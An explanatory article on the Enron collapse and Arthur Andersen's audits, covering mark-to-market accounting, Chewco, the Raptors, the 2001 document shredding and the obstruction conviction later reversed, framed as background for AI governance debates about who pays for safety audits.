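# Enron and Arthur Andersen: how an auditor failed, and what AI governance writers draw from it

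## Enron, its accounts and its auditor

Enron Corporation, an energy company in Houston, Texas, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. For several years it had published accounts that overstated its profits and left out much of its debt, and Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved them each year. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005. Many people concluded that Andersen had gone along with Enron because Enron paid it so well. Writers on AI governance have since used that explanation in discussing who should check AI developers' safety claims and who should pay for the checks.

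### What an auditor does

In an audit, an outside firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated under accounting rules. The company's managers prepare the accounts. The auditor checks a sample of transactions against the underlying records, looks at the company's controls over its bookkeeping, and questions the estimates behind the figures. Nobody retraces every transaction at a large company, and a full forensic search usually starts only when someone already has evidence of fraud. An auditor who finds nothing seriously wrong signs a "clean" opinion.

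That opinion is for people outside the company, such as current and prospective shareholders and lenders, who cannot inspect the books themselves. In a 1984 case about a different firm, Arthur Young, the Supreme Court called this a "public watchdog" function and held that the auditor's ultimate allegiance is to creditors, shareholders and the investing public.

A company under audit chooses and pays its own auditor. This auditee-pays model goes back to 1933, when Congress first required companies selling securities to the public to have their accounts audited. Several senators suggested using government auditors. The accounting profession objected that the market was too large and complex for that, and Congress left the job to private firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates what companies disclose, reads some of their filings but does not audit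 their accounts.

A company's audit committee, made up of its own directors, acts as an intermediary between the auditor and the managers. Enron's had six members, and its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. The committee approved the financial statements and was supposed to ensure that Andersen was independent, with no financial or personal ties to Enron that could sway its judgement or appear to.

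### Enron's business and its managers

Enron started out with pipelines and power plants. During the 1990s it became a trader, buying and selling contracts to deliver gas and electricity much as others trade wheat or shares, and it later moved into broadband networks. Its reported revenue rose from $40 billion in 1999 to $100 billion in 2000. Jickling (2003) writes in *The Enron Collapse* that only months before its bankruptcy, Enron was widely regarded as one of the most innovative and best-managed businesses in the United States.

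Trading made Enron unusually dependent on how its accounts looked. It needed large credit lines to settle its contracts at the end of each business day, and cheap credit required an investment-grade rating from agencies such as Moody's. But its trading profits swung widely from quarter to quarter, and many of its new investments brought in little cash for their first one to three years. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron responded by concentrating on the figures the agencies looked at, aiming for more cash flow, less debt and smoother earnings. Its executives also had a personal stake in the results, since much of their pay came as stock options. For 2000, the company paid almost $750 million in cash bonuses, against a net income of $975 million.

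Kenneth Lay had chaired Enron's board since 1986 and was chief executive for most of that time. Jeffrey Skilling ran the gas-trading unit in the early 1990s, rose to president, and succeeded Lay as chief executive in February 2001. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, arranged much of the financing that kept debt out of Enron's accounts. He also ran investment partnerships that did business with Enron, with the board's permission. David Duncan was the Andersen partner in charge of the Enron account from 1997.

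### Booking twenty years of profit on the first day

Under conventional accounting, a company that signs a long supply contract records the profit year by year as it delivers. Under mark-to-market accounting, the company records the contract at its estimated present value when it signs, and books every later change in that value as profit or loss, before the cash arrives.

Present value is what a stream of future payments is worth today, given that money due later is worth less than money in hand. If the company expects to earn C₁ in the first year, C₂ in the second and so on for n years, and discounts at a yearly rate r, then

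PV = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

When the yearly amount C is always the same, this shortens to

PV = C × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r

Suppose a company signs a 20-year contract from which it expects to earn $10 million at the end of each year, and it discounts those earnings at 8%. At that rate, $1 a year for 20 years is worth about $9.82 today, so the company records the contract in its accounts at about $98 million on the first day.

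| Invented contract, $ million | Profit, conventional | Profit, mark-to-market | Cash received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On signing | 0 | 98.2 | 0 |
| During the first year | 10 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Whole 20 years, including signing | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The total profit is the same either way if the forecast is right, but the company reports nearly half of it at once and the rest gradually as each payment comes nearer. A company that wants to report more profit next year than this year therefore has to keep signing more or bigger contracts. Critics in the business press pointed this out about Enron as early as 1993.

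The larger difficulty is the forecast. Suppose that a few days after signing, the managers decide the contract will earn $12 million a year instead of $10 million. Its present value rises to about $118 million, and the company books the difference, roughly $20 million, as profit. No cash has come in and the customer has agreed to nothing new. (A lower forecast would force the company to book a loss, which gives managers a reason not to lower it.)

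Mark-to-market accounting is not deceptive in itself. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American lenders kept failing investments on their books at the original cost, and mark-to-market accounting would have exposed the losses. Anyone can check the valuation of a short-term, standard gas contract against the prices an exchange publishes. But long or unusual contracts often had no market price, so Enron valued them with its own models, which relied on assumptions about such things as gas prices years ahead and the pace of deregulation.

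### What the SEC and Andersen accepted

In June 1991, Enron asked the SEC to let its gas-trading unit use mark-to-market accounting, arguing that the unit was a commodity trader and that such traders commonly used the method. Andersen supplied a letter calling the method preferable in these circumstances, and Ernst & Young, another large firm, wrote that it was consistent with accounting rules. The SEC's staff were wary and suggested that Enron might first publish mark-to-market figures alongside its conventional ones until it was clearer how reliable the new figures were. Enron resisted and assured the staff that the measurements would not depend much on subjective judgement.

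On 30 January 1992 the SEC's chief accountant wrote that he would not object to Enron using mark-to-market accounting, starting with that year's accounts. He relied on Enron's statements that it would use market prices where they existed and objective data where they did not, and that the auditors could verify how it split each contract's risks. Enron replied twelve days later that it would also apply the method to 1991, a year earlier than the letter allowed, and the SEC apparently never answered.

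The SEC had accepted mark-to-market accounting for one gas-trading unit, on conditions that only Andersen could check. Enron later used the method in other subsidiaries, including its retail arm, which sold long-term energy contracts to large businesses and paid bonuses on the full marked value of each deal. The SEC did not review Enron's annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000. By 2000, trading gains that Enron had booked but not yet collected made up more than half of its $1.41 billion pre-tax profit.

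Andersen's partners knew how uncertain such figures were. In February 2001, 14 senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them wrote in an email the next day that they had discussed Enron's mark-to-market earnings and the fact that these were "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron. After its bankruptcy, Enron announced that it would cut the value of its trading assets and related collateral by $10 billion.

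### The Blockbuster venture

In July 2000 Enron and Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, announced a 20-year agreement to deliver films to homes over Enron's broadband network. The service never got beyond a trial in Seattle, Portland, New York and American Fork, Utah.

Enron nevertheless reported $111 million of profit from the Blockbuster agreement. The fullest account is in the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, from a civil suit against seven former executives and employees of the broadband subsidiary, so what follows is one side's allegations. Enron first formed a joint venture and assigned the agreement to it. Enron then sold an interest in the venture at a price based on the agreement's possible future revenue, and immediately booked gains of $53 million in the last quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001. Each gain enabled the broadband subsidiary to meet its earnings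 target. Enron called the scheme Project Braveheart.

The money came from an arm of the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce, which invested $115.2 million. According to Sound & Vision's *Blockbuster Baffled by Enron Claims*, the bank invested because it was promised almost all of Enron's share of the venture's earnings for ten years. The article also says Blockbuster's executives knew nothing about the profits Enron was claiming.

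Strictly speaking, this was not a mark-to-market gain like the one in the invented example, because the figure rested on a sale and not just on a forecast. A sale should be better evidence of value, but the $115 million paid for a share in future film rentals was good evidence only if the people putting up the money stood to lose it. The SEC alleged that Enron's partner in the joint venture did not, because Enron had guaranteed it an early exit at a fixed rate of return.

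The Blockbuster agreement fell through in March 2001 (The Washington Times, 2003), in the same quarter as the second gain. Each company blamed the other, according to Next TV's *Blockbuster-Enron Deal Fades to Black*. Enron later had to reverse the gains. Andersen's clean opinion on the 2000 accounts had covered the first gain, of $53 million. The second gain, of $58 million, fell in 2001, a year for which Enron never filed an annual report.

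### Andersen at Enron

Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients. In 2000 it paid the firm about $52 million, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million was for consulting and other non-audit work. Non-audit fees had first exceeded the audit fee in 1999.

Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit. Internal auditors normally work for the company itself, testing its controls and records through the year and reporting to its managers and directors. The outside auditor then decides how far to trust their work. Andersen did both jobs at Enron, in what Enron called an "integrated audit", and advised on the design of complicated transactions before auditing the results, so it was reviewing its own work. Jaedicke told Senate investigators that Enron benefited significantly from having Andersen involved day to day and from the start of the most complex deals. Michael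 Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the integrated audit "a terrible idea".

The two firms were also close in more ordinary ways. Andersen's team had permanent offices in Enron's Houston headquarters, and a number of former Andersen employees worked for Enron. They included Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, whose figures Duncan's team had to check, and Sherron Watkins, the vice-president who later warned Lay about the accounts.

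Enron and Andersen were also political allies. In June 2000 the SEC proposed to bar auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. That September Lay wrote to the SEC's chairman opposing the plan, and Duncan later testified that he and an Andersen lobbyist had asked Lay to write. After strong objections from the accounting profession and Congress, the SEC settled mainly for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors.

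Andersen passed some of its worries on to the directors. At an audit committee meeting in London in February 1999, Duncan's team handed out a one-page table that rated several of Enron's accounting practices as high risk. In his notes for the meeting, Duncan wrote that Andersen was "on board" with the practices but that many of them "push limits". Thomas Bauer, a colleague who was there, confirmed through his lawyer that they had discussed this with the committee. Similar briefings followed once or twice a year until 2001. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that at the London meeting Andersen recommended no change and no director asked for one. The directors told the investigators that Andersen had never objected to a particular transaction and had given Enron a clean opinion every year. Jaedicke did not remember hearing that the accounting pushed limits. He remembered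 that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt about these deals, even without managers in the room, Andersen usually said it was comfortable with them.

Outside those meetings there was almost no contact. No member of the audit committee whom the investigators interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen.

### The collapse, August to December 2001

Skilling resigned on 14 August 2001, after six months as chief executive, and Lay took the post back. The next day Watkins wrote to Lay that she feared Enron would "implode" in accounting scandals. In late September Lay still told employees in an online chat that the shares were "an incredible bargain", according to a newspaper report that Senator John McCain quoted at the hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Collapse of Enron* (2005).

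On 16 October Enron reported a third-quarter loss, its first loss in four years. The results included a pre-tax charge of about $710 million for closing the Raptors, special-purpose entities Enron had used to hide investment losses. Lay then told analysts that Enron was reducing shareholders' equity (what remains of a company's assets after its debts) by $1.2 billion. Andersen had recommended the accounting behind most of that reduction but had since decided that it broke the rules. Most of the directors learned about the reduction from the *Wall Street Journal*.

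*Enron*, a chronology by Anderson (2002) for the Congressional Research Service, dates the events that followed. On 22 October Enron disclosed that the SEC was asking about its dealings with related parties, and two days later Jeffrey McMahon replaced Fastow as chief financial officer. By the end of the month the SEC had opened a formal investigation, and Enron's board had set up its own inquiry under William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school.

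On 8 November, Enron restated its accounts back to 1997, cutting about $500 million from its earlier profits, mainly because it should have consolidated Chewco and other entities that it had treated as separate. The next day, Dynegy, a smaller energy company, agreed to a merger, which briefly looked like a rescue.

On 19 November, Enron disclosed in its quarterly report that it might have to repay almost $4 billion early if its share price or credit rating fell below certain levels. Its annual report for 2000 had mentioned these terms without giving the amount. On 28 November the rating agencies cut Enron's bonds below investment grade, to junk status, and the Dynegy merger collapsed the same day. Enron and 13 of its subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy on Sunday 2 December. Its shares, which had been worth more than $80 within the past year, were trading below $1. The next day it announced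 that it was laying off more than 4,000 people.

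## The special-purpose entities that Andersen accepted

Chewco and the Raptors were special-purpose entities, separate legal entities that a company sets up for a narrow task such as holding assets or borrowing against them. Such entities were legal and common, but Enron's were unusual in their number and in who ran them. In October 2000 Enron's directors saw a chart showing that $27 billion of the company's $60 billion in assets was held by entities outside its accounts.

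*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) gives the fullest account of these entities. Enron's board commissioned the inquiry as the company was failing. The inquiry's lawyers interviewed more than 65 people but could not compel anyone to talk, and Fastow answered almost none of their questions. Andersen let the lawyers read some of its working papers but would not hand over copies or let them interview its staff.

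### The 3% rule

A company normally has to consolidate any entity it controls, which means including the entity's assets, debts and results in its own accounts. In the 1990s accountants recognised an exception for special-purpose entities, which had grown out of leasing deals. A company could leave such an entity out if an independent owner controlled it and had made a substantial equity investment that stayed at risk throughout. Equity absorbs losses before lenders do. The SEC's staff treated 3% of the entity's total capital as the minimum and said that some entities would need more.

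Under the 3% rule, an entity with $100 million of capital could borrow $97 million of it, even with the company guaranteeing the loans, and stay off the company's accounts if an outsider stood to lose the other $3 million. If someone had promised the outsider its money back, that money was not at risk and did not count toward the 3%. If an entity fell even slightly short of 3%, the company had to include the whole entity in its accounts, with all its debts.

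### Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash. Because the two shared control, Enron did not consolidate JEDI. Four years later Enron wanted CalPERS to join a bigger partnership, and agreed to have CalPERS's share of JEDI bought out for $383 million. Unless Enron found a new independent partner, it would have to include JEDI's debts in its own accounts.

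Fastow offered to run the buyer himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would then have to disclose his role to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, who worked for him, took the job. They called the new entity Chewco, after the *Star Wars* character Chewbacca. They could not find any outside investors, and at the end of December 1997 they financed it like this:

| Chewco's capital | $ million |
| --- | --- |
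| Loan from Barclays Bank, guaranteed by Enron | 240 |
| Advance from JEDI itself | 132 |
| "Equity loans" from Barclays, through two shell companies | 11.4 |
| Kopper's own money | 0.1 |
| Total | 383.5 |

The last two sources add up to $11.5 million, which is three per cent of $383.5 million. The Barclays papers were worded so that the bank could call its $11.4 million a loan while Enron called it equity. According to Powers and colleagues, that was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also wanted security, so on 30 December JEDI, which had just sold one of its investments, wired $6.6 million of Chewco's share of the proceeds into reserve accounts pledged to repaying the bank.

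Barclays could now lose at most $4.8 million. Even counting Kopper's contribution, about 1.3% of Chewco's capital was at risk, less than half of what the rule required. Enron should have consolidated Chewco from the start, and JEDI with it, since JEDI could stay out only if Enron's partner in it was independent. When Enron finally did so in November 2001, the correction reached back to 1997:

| Year | Net income first reported, $ million | Cut from consolidating Chewco and JEDI | Debt added at year end |
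| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

These cuts come to $405 million, about four-fifths of the restatement. This is probably partly because JEDI owned 12 million Enron shares. A company generally may not count a rise in its own share price as income, but Enron had been booking part of JEDI's gains on those shares, using a formula that it and Andersen had apparently worked out in 1996. Andersen's working papers show $126 million of such gains in the first quarter of 2000 alone. When the shares fell a year later, Enron left out its $90 million share of the loss. Its accountants said Andersen had told them that because Enron no longer recorded the gains, it should not record the losses either.

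Kopper and a friend had put $125,000 into Chewco. Enron paid them more than $10 million for it.

### Fastow's partnerships

The board allowed Fastow to run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, both set up in 1999. Most of the money came from outside investors. About 50 of them, including banks, a foundation and a teachers' pension fund, promised LJM2 a total of $394 million.

Some of the deals were simple sales. In the second half of 1999 the partnerships bought seven assets from Enron, mostly just before it closed its quarterly or annual accounts, and Enron later bought five of them back. LJM1, for example, paid $11.3 million for a 13% stake in a Brazilian power project. Enron said its smaller holding no longer gave it control of the project, which let it book $65 million of mark-to-market profit on a related gas contract. The project then ran into serious trouble, and Enron bought the stake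 back for $14.4 million. One employee told investigators that Fastow had described a clear understanding that Enron would buy back the stake if no other buyer appeared. If that is right, LJM1's money was never at risk and Enron should not have booked the profit.

Other deals were meant to protect Enron from losses on its investments. The first covered its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had bought the shares for $10 million, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million, but Enron had agreed not to sell them before the end of the year. LJM1 set up an entity that promised to buy them at a fixed price if they fell. That promise was a liability of about $104 million. The entity held $3.75 million in cash and $80 million in Enron shares, so its liabilities exceeded its assets from the first day. Andersen accepted the entity even though it had no equity to meet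 the 3% rule.

### How a Raptor worked

Enron used the same idea on a larger scale in 2000. It had booked large mark-to-market gains on stakes in other companies, and any fall in their value would now reduce its profits. A company can usually guard against this with a hedge, a contract under which someone else is paid to bear the loss. Enron's stakes were so big and hard to sell that outsiders would not take on the risk, so Enron and LJM2 created four entities, the Raptors, to stand in for an outside party.

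LJM2 put $30 million in cash into the first Raptor. Enron put in $1,000 in cash, a $50 million promissory note, and its own shares and contracts for more shares, which together were worth about $537 million at market prices. The Raptor could not sell the shares for three years, so Enron valued the shares and contracts 35% lower and took a $400 million IOU from the Raptor in return for everything it had put in. The Raptor then held about $617 million in assets at market prices and owed Enron $400 million. Enron treated the $217 million difference as money available to cover its losses.

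There was also an unwritten understanding that the Raptor would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received $41 million or a 30% annual return, whichever was greater. To supply the cash, Enron paid the Raptor $41 million for a put option, which gave Enron the right to sell it 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each six months later. The shares were trading at $68, so Enron was paying for a bet that its own share price would drop. In August 2000 the two sides settled the option early, and the Raptor paid LJM2 its $41 million. The payment was recorded as profit on LJM2's investment, so on paper LJM2 still had $30 million invested. But in April 2001 Fastow told his own investors that their return did not depend on how the hedges turned out, because LJM2 had already got its capital back, with a profit.

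Enron then used the Raptor to hedge its stakes. Suppose one of them lost $100 million. Enron recorded the loss, but also recorded a gain of $100 million, which the Raptor now owed it, so its reported profit stayed the same. But the Raptor could pay only out of the Enron shares that Enron had given it, so Enron's shareholders bore the loss just as they would have without a hedge. If Enron's shares fell at the same time, the Raptor could not pay at all. The board's finance committee was broadly aware of this. Notes from its May 2000 meeting include this line about the plan: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility" (P&L is profit and loss).

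Because nobody on the other side minded losing money, Enron could also backdate contracts. Enron and the first Raptor agreed on many of their contracts in mid-September 2000 but dated them 3 August, the day shares in Avici Systems, one of Enron's biggest holdings, reached their all-time high of $162.50. By mid-September the shares had fallen to about $95. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened.

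In little more than a year the Raptors kept almost $1 billion of investment losses out of Enron's profits. Powers and colleagues worked out what each quarter would have looked like without them:

| Quarter | Pre-tax earnings reported, $ million | Without the Raptors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third, 2000 | 364 | 295 |
| Fourth, 2000 | 286 | –176 |
| First, 2001 | 536 | 281 |
| Second, 2001 | 530 | 490 |
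| Third, 2001 (before the charge for closing them) | –210 | –461 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 |

The arrangement started to fail within months, as Enron's investments and its own shares both fell. By March 2001 two of the Raptors were $504 million short. Enron let them draw on the other two, promised those two up to 30 million more of its shares, and booked a loss of only $36.6 million. By late summer the shortfall had returned, and in September Enron closed all four.

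Most of the $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity corrected a separate mistake. If a company issues $100 million of shares and the buyer pays with an IOU, accounting rules deduct the IOU from equity, so total equity does not change until the buyer pays cash. Enron had instead counted the Raptors' IOUs as assets and raised its equity by the full amount, $172 million in 2000 and $828 million in early 2001. Correcting this removed $1 billion, and closing the Raptors accounted for the other $200 million.

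### What Andersen did

According to Enron's records, the company paid Andersen $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, on top of regular audit fees. About $1.3 million of this was for the Raptors. Both sums are small compared with the $52 million Enron paid the firm in 2000 alone.

Andersen's experts had disliked the LJM partnerships from the beginning. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, of the Professional Standards Group, which advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult questions, wrote to Duncan that a venture run by the chief financial officer was "terrible from a business point of view". Duncan replied that he "couldn't agree more". He had told Fastow that Andersen would accept such a venture only if Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board approved it. They did, and Andersen went along. A year later, when the finance committee was considering the first Raptor,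 it heard that Andersen was "comfortable" with it. The directors were relying on Andersen to deal with the accounting, while Andersen had left the conflict of interest to them.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Andersen had internally placed Enron in its "maximum" risk category in both 1999 and 2000, partly because of "form over substance transactions". In his briefings to the directors, Duncan used the milder term "high risk".

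When the 14 partners met on 5 February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, they spent much of the time on the LJM partnerships. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, his earnings, the amount Enron was keeping off its balance sheet, and whether Andersen's tests were good enough to understand the deals. They kept Enron because Andersen appeared to have "the appropriate people and processes in place". A week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the related-party disclosures and would sign another clean opinion. Powers and colleagues criticised the firm for not passing on the partners' doubts.

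Carl Bass, another member of the Professional Standards Group, had objected to the accounting for some of Enron's deals with the partnerships. In March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron work at Enron's request. The directors told the Senate investigators that they had known nothing about it.

### Andersen's defence

Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, testified to Congress on 12 December 2001, ten days after the bankruptcy. On Chewco, he said Andersen had known in 1997 that $11.4 million came from a large bank and had concluded that the money met the 3% test, but had not known about the cash reserve. By his account, Enron withheld important documents until the autumn of 2001, and Andersen warned it of "possible illegal acts" after receiving them. He admitted that the audit team had been wrong in 1999 to judge that the Rhythms entity met the 3% test. The working papers suggest that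 at least some of the team's calculations used the full market price of the Enron shares, without a discount for the restrictions on selling them.

Powers and his colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove what Berardino said about Chewco. Some evidence supports him. When Enron bought Chewco out in 2001, the contract described one payment only as "breakage costs", apparently in part because a vague label was less likely to catch Andersen's attention. But Andersen knew in 1997 that JEDI had paid Chewco $16.6 million, and had traced the cash to JEDI's records. The $6.6 million for the reserve came out of that payment. Andersen's refusal to give interviews did not help its defense, but it is unclear whether a careful auditor would have traced the money one step further.

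Andersen also attacked the report, saying that it shielded Enron's board and managers by shifting the blame to others. There was some reason for suspicion, because Herbert Winokur, one of the three authors, had chaired the finance committee that recommended the first Raptor. At the hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), Representative John Dingell called the report "devastating" but worried about Winokur's part in it. However, Winokur took no part in the passages that judged the board, and the other two authors concluded that it had failed in its duties. They were perhaps too generous in saying that the directors had reasonably relied on Andersen, given the warnings that Senate investigators later found in the directors' own papers, but blaming the board more would not excuse the accounting.

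The excuse of missing papers is strongest for Chewco's reserve. It may also apply to some of the asset sales, if Enron secretly promised the partnerships that they would not lose money. It is much weaker for the Raptors. Andersen helped to design them, knew that Enron's own shares backed them, and advised on them until they closed. Powers and colleagues wrote that there was "no question" that Andersen's accountants were in a position to understand all the critical features. It remains disputed whether Andersen approved the entries that inflated equity in March 2001. Enron's accountants said it had, and Andersen apparently denied it.

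Andersen's audit team also may not have followed the advice of the firm's own experts. In December 2000 Enron had the four Raptors guarantee one another's debts for 45 days, to avoid booking a loss on the weaker two at year end. In a memo dated 28 December, the audit team agreed with this treatment and recorded that it had consulted two partners in Chicago. According to a second version of the memo, those partners had advised that the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid the loss. The second version is dated 12 October 2001, four days before Enron announced what the Raptors had cost.

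## The document destruction, the conviction and its reversal

On 12 October 2001, the date on the second version of that memo, Andersen's in-house lawyer Nancy Temple sent a colleague a short email about the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents. Within two weeks, Andersen's Houston office shredded more than a ton of paper in a single day. The criminal case against Andersen was about those weeks, and prosecutors never charged the firm over the audits themselves.

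### October and November 2001

Andersen's policy told staff to keep one central file for each audit, containing only what supported the firm's work, and to destroy drafts, notes and other leftovers. If anyone threatened litigation, staff were to keep everything related to it. Most people had ignored the policy. Duncan later testified that he had never before given or received an instruction to follow it.

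By late September Andersen's managers knew that Duncan's team had let Enron combine the Raptors' results against the advice of the firm's own experts. Temple joined the group handling the crisis on 28 September. Landsman (2003), in *Death of an Accountant*, quotes her notes from the trial record. On 1 October she wrote "What documents should we keep?" and then "Historically, keep everything". On 8 October Andersen hired outside lawyers, and the next day Temple noted that "some SEC investigation" was "highly probable". (The SEC had in fact opened an informal inquiry in late August, after a critical article in the *Wall Street Journal*, but had not yet told Enron.)

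The Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) recounts what followed. On 10 October Michael Odom, a partner who supervised Duncan, spoke at a training session for 89 employees, ten of whom worked on Enron. He urged them all to follow the firm's retention policy. If they destroyed something in the normal way and somebody sued the next day, he said, "that's great", because anything of interest would be "gone and irretrievable". Two days later Temple logged Enron in the firm's computer system as a possible government investigation. At about the same time she emailed Odom, suggesting that he "consider reminding the engagement team", Duncan's group of auditors, "of our documentation and retention policy".

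On 16 October Enron announced its third-quarter loss and described the main charge as "non-recurring". Duncan had warned Enron against the phrase and wrote a memo recording that Andersen thought it misleading. Temple advised him to cut the word "misleading" and to remove any sign that the memo had gone to her or the firm's other lawyers. She told an outside lawyer that otherwise people might say Andersen "had a responsibility to follow up".

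The SEC wrote to Enron on 17 October asking for documents, and Enron sent Andersen a copy of the letter on 19 October. That day Temple sent the document policy to one of the firm's accounting experts. On a conference call on 20 October she told everyone to make sure they followed it. On a call with analysts on 23 October, Lay refused to answer some questions because of possible lawsuits and the SEC inquiry. After that call, Duncan summoned Andersen's whole Enron team to an urgent meeting and told them to comply with the policy.

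Before 24 October, the Houston office had never shredded more than 900 pounds of paper in a day. It shredded 925 pounds that day, 2,380 pounds on the 25th and 520 pounds on the 26th. Staff also deleted emails at about three times the usual rate. Staff in London destroyed Enron files too. In Portland, Oregon, the reminder so surprised the senior accountants that they discussed it and told their juniors to keep everything.

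Some people in Houston objected as well. On 26 October John Riley, a partner who had once worked at the SEC, saw Duncan shredding and told him this "wouldn't be the best time in the world" for it. Five days later David Stulb, an Andersen forensic investigator, saw Duncan pick up a document with the words "smoking gun" on it and begin to destroy it, saying "we don't need this". Stulb warned him to keep documents and told Temple that Duncan needed advice.

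The SEC had opened its formal investigation on 30 October, and it subpoenaed Enron and Andersen on 8 November. The next day Duncan's secretary emailed the team: "No more shredding."

Andersen reported the destruction to the SEC and the Justice Department on 4 January 2002 and fired Duncan on 15 January. In a rebuttal published that March, its lawyers said the firm still had about 1,500 boxes of papers from the offices of people who had worked on Enron. They said they had also recovered thousands of deleted emails from backup tapes and found nothing incriminating in them. That suggests the loss may have been limited, but nobody can check what the shredded papers contained.

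### Why prosecutors charged the whole firm

A grand jury indicted Andersen on 7 March 2002, and the Justice Department made the indictment public a week later. It contained a single count, under 18 U.S.C. 1512(b). That statute punishes anyone who "knowingly uses intimidation or physical force, threatens, or corruptly persuades another person", intending to make someone withhold documents from an "official proceeding" or destroy them to prevent their use in one.

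Section 1512 applied even if a proceeding was not "pending or about to be instituted". The older obstruction laws applied only if one was already under way, and Andersen's lawyers argued that none was. Oddly, section 1512 covered someone who persuaded others to shred documents but not someone who shredded them personally. Prosecutors therefore had to show that Andersen, acting through people such as Duncan and Temple, had corruptly persuaded its own employees to shred documents.

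Andersen said that a few people in Houston were to blame and that charging the firm would ruin thousands who had never worked on the Enron account. Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, explained that this failed as a legal argument because a firm is legally responsible for what its people do in the course of their jobs. The Houston office had no separate legal existence, so prosecutors had to charge either the whole firm or none of it.

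They also thought milder measures had already failed. Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company and an Andersen client since 1971, had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion between 1992 and 1996. The SEC found that Andersen had knowingly or recklessly approved false accounts. In June 2001, four months before the shredding, the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, paying a $7 million fine and accepting a permanent injunction against further violations of the securities laws. The SEC also suspended a senior partner, Robert Kutsenda, from practising before it. By then Andersen had promoted Kutsenda to head its global risk management, and he had drawn up the document policy of February 2000 that Temple later invoked.

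In 1996 Andersen had settled federal fraud charges over its work for Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company, through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold off as long as a company keeps to agreed terms. Andersen had destroyed "extraneous" documents in that case as well.

Prosecutors could also point to the Waste Management injunction as a motive for the destruction. If the SEC found that Andersen had approved more false accounts, it could punish the firm for breaking the injunction, and Temple's notes of 9 October mention this risk. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* argued that Temple and others had used a widely ignored policy to remove harmful material from the files.

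Andersen proposed another deferred prosecution. It offered to discipline those responsible, accept an outside monitor and adopt reforms drawn up by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The talks failed mainly because the Justice Department insisted that the firm itself admit wrongdoing, while Andersen would admit only wrongdoing by some of its employees. Andersen also feared that it would lose its state licences if it made such an admission, and the SEC would not promise to let it keep auditing public companies.

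### Duncan's testimony and the verdict

Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction on 9 April and agreed to testify. The trial began in Houston on 6 May, before Judge Melinda Harmon. Duncan told the jury he had ordered his team to follow the policy because of Enron's losses, the news reports, the lawsuits and the SEC inquiry. He was the government's main witness, but not an ideal one. Until he made his plea deal, which protected him from other Enron-related charges, he had insisted that he was innocent. He also admitted feeling that Andersen had treated him unfairly.

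Most of the other witnesses worked for Andersen and were loyal to it. Several senior partners denied expecting the SEC to investigate, which was hard to believe because they dealt with the SEC for a living. Others testified that they had deleted emails without meaning to hide anything, and that accountants relied on lawyers to tell them when to keep documents. Landsman points out that this last argument drew attention to what Andersen's own lawyer, Temple, had been telling people. She refused to testify, invoking her constitutional right not to incriminate herself.

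The jurors began evenly split. After seven days they told Judge Harmon they could not agree, and she urged them to keep trying. On 15 June, after ten days of deliberation, they found Andersen guilty. Some jurors told the *Houston Chronicle* that they had agreed Temple acted corruptly when she edited Duncan's memo about Enron's earnings announcement, and that they had not relied on Duncan or the shredding. The conviction may therefore have depended on the edits to one memo, though the verdict gave no reasons. Harmon later sentenced the firm to five years' probation and a fine of $500,000.

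### What the Supreme Court decided

An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2004. On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it, because Harmon had given the jury the wrong instructions about the law.

The first fault concerned the words "knowingly" and "corruptly". A standard instruction for a related offence defined "corruptly" as "knowingly and dishonestly", with the intent to "subvert or undermine" a proceeding. At the government's request, Harmon left out "dishonestly" and added "impede". She also told jurors they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that "impede" can just mean to get in the way, and that people often persuade others, quite properly, to withhold things from the government, as when a lawyer advises a client to keep privileged papers back or a manager tells staff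 to follow an ordinary document policy. He concluded that only people "conscious of wrongdoing" could be guilty of this offence.

The second fault was that the jurors could convict without linking the persuasion to any particular proceeding. The government relied on the rule that a proceeding need not be pending. Rehnquist answered that it must still be foreseen, and that the persuader was guilty only if they had in mind a particular proceeding in which the documents might matter.

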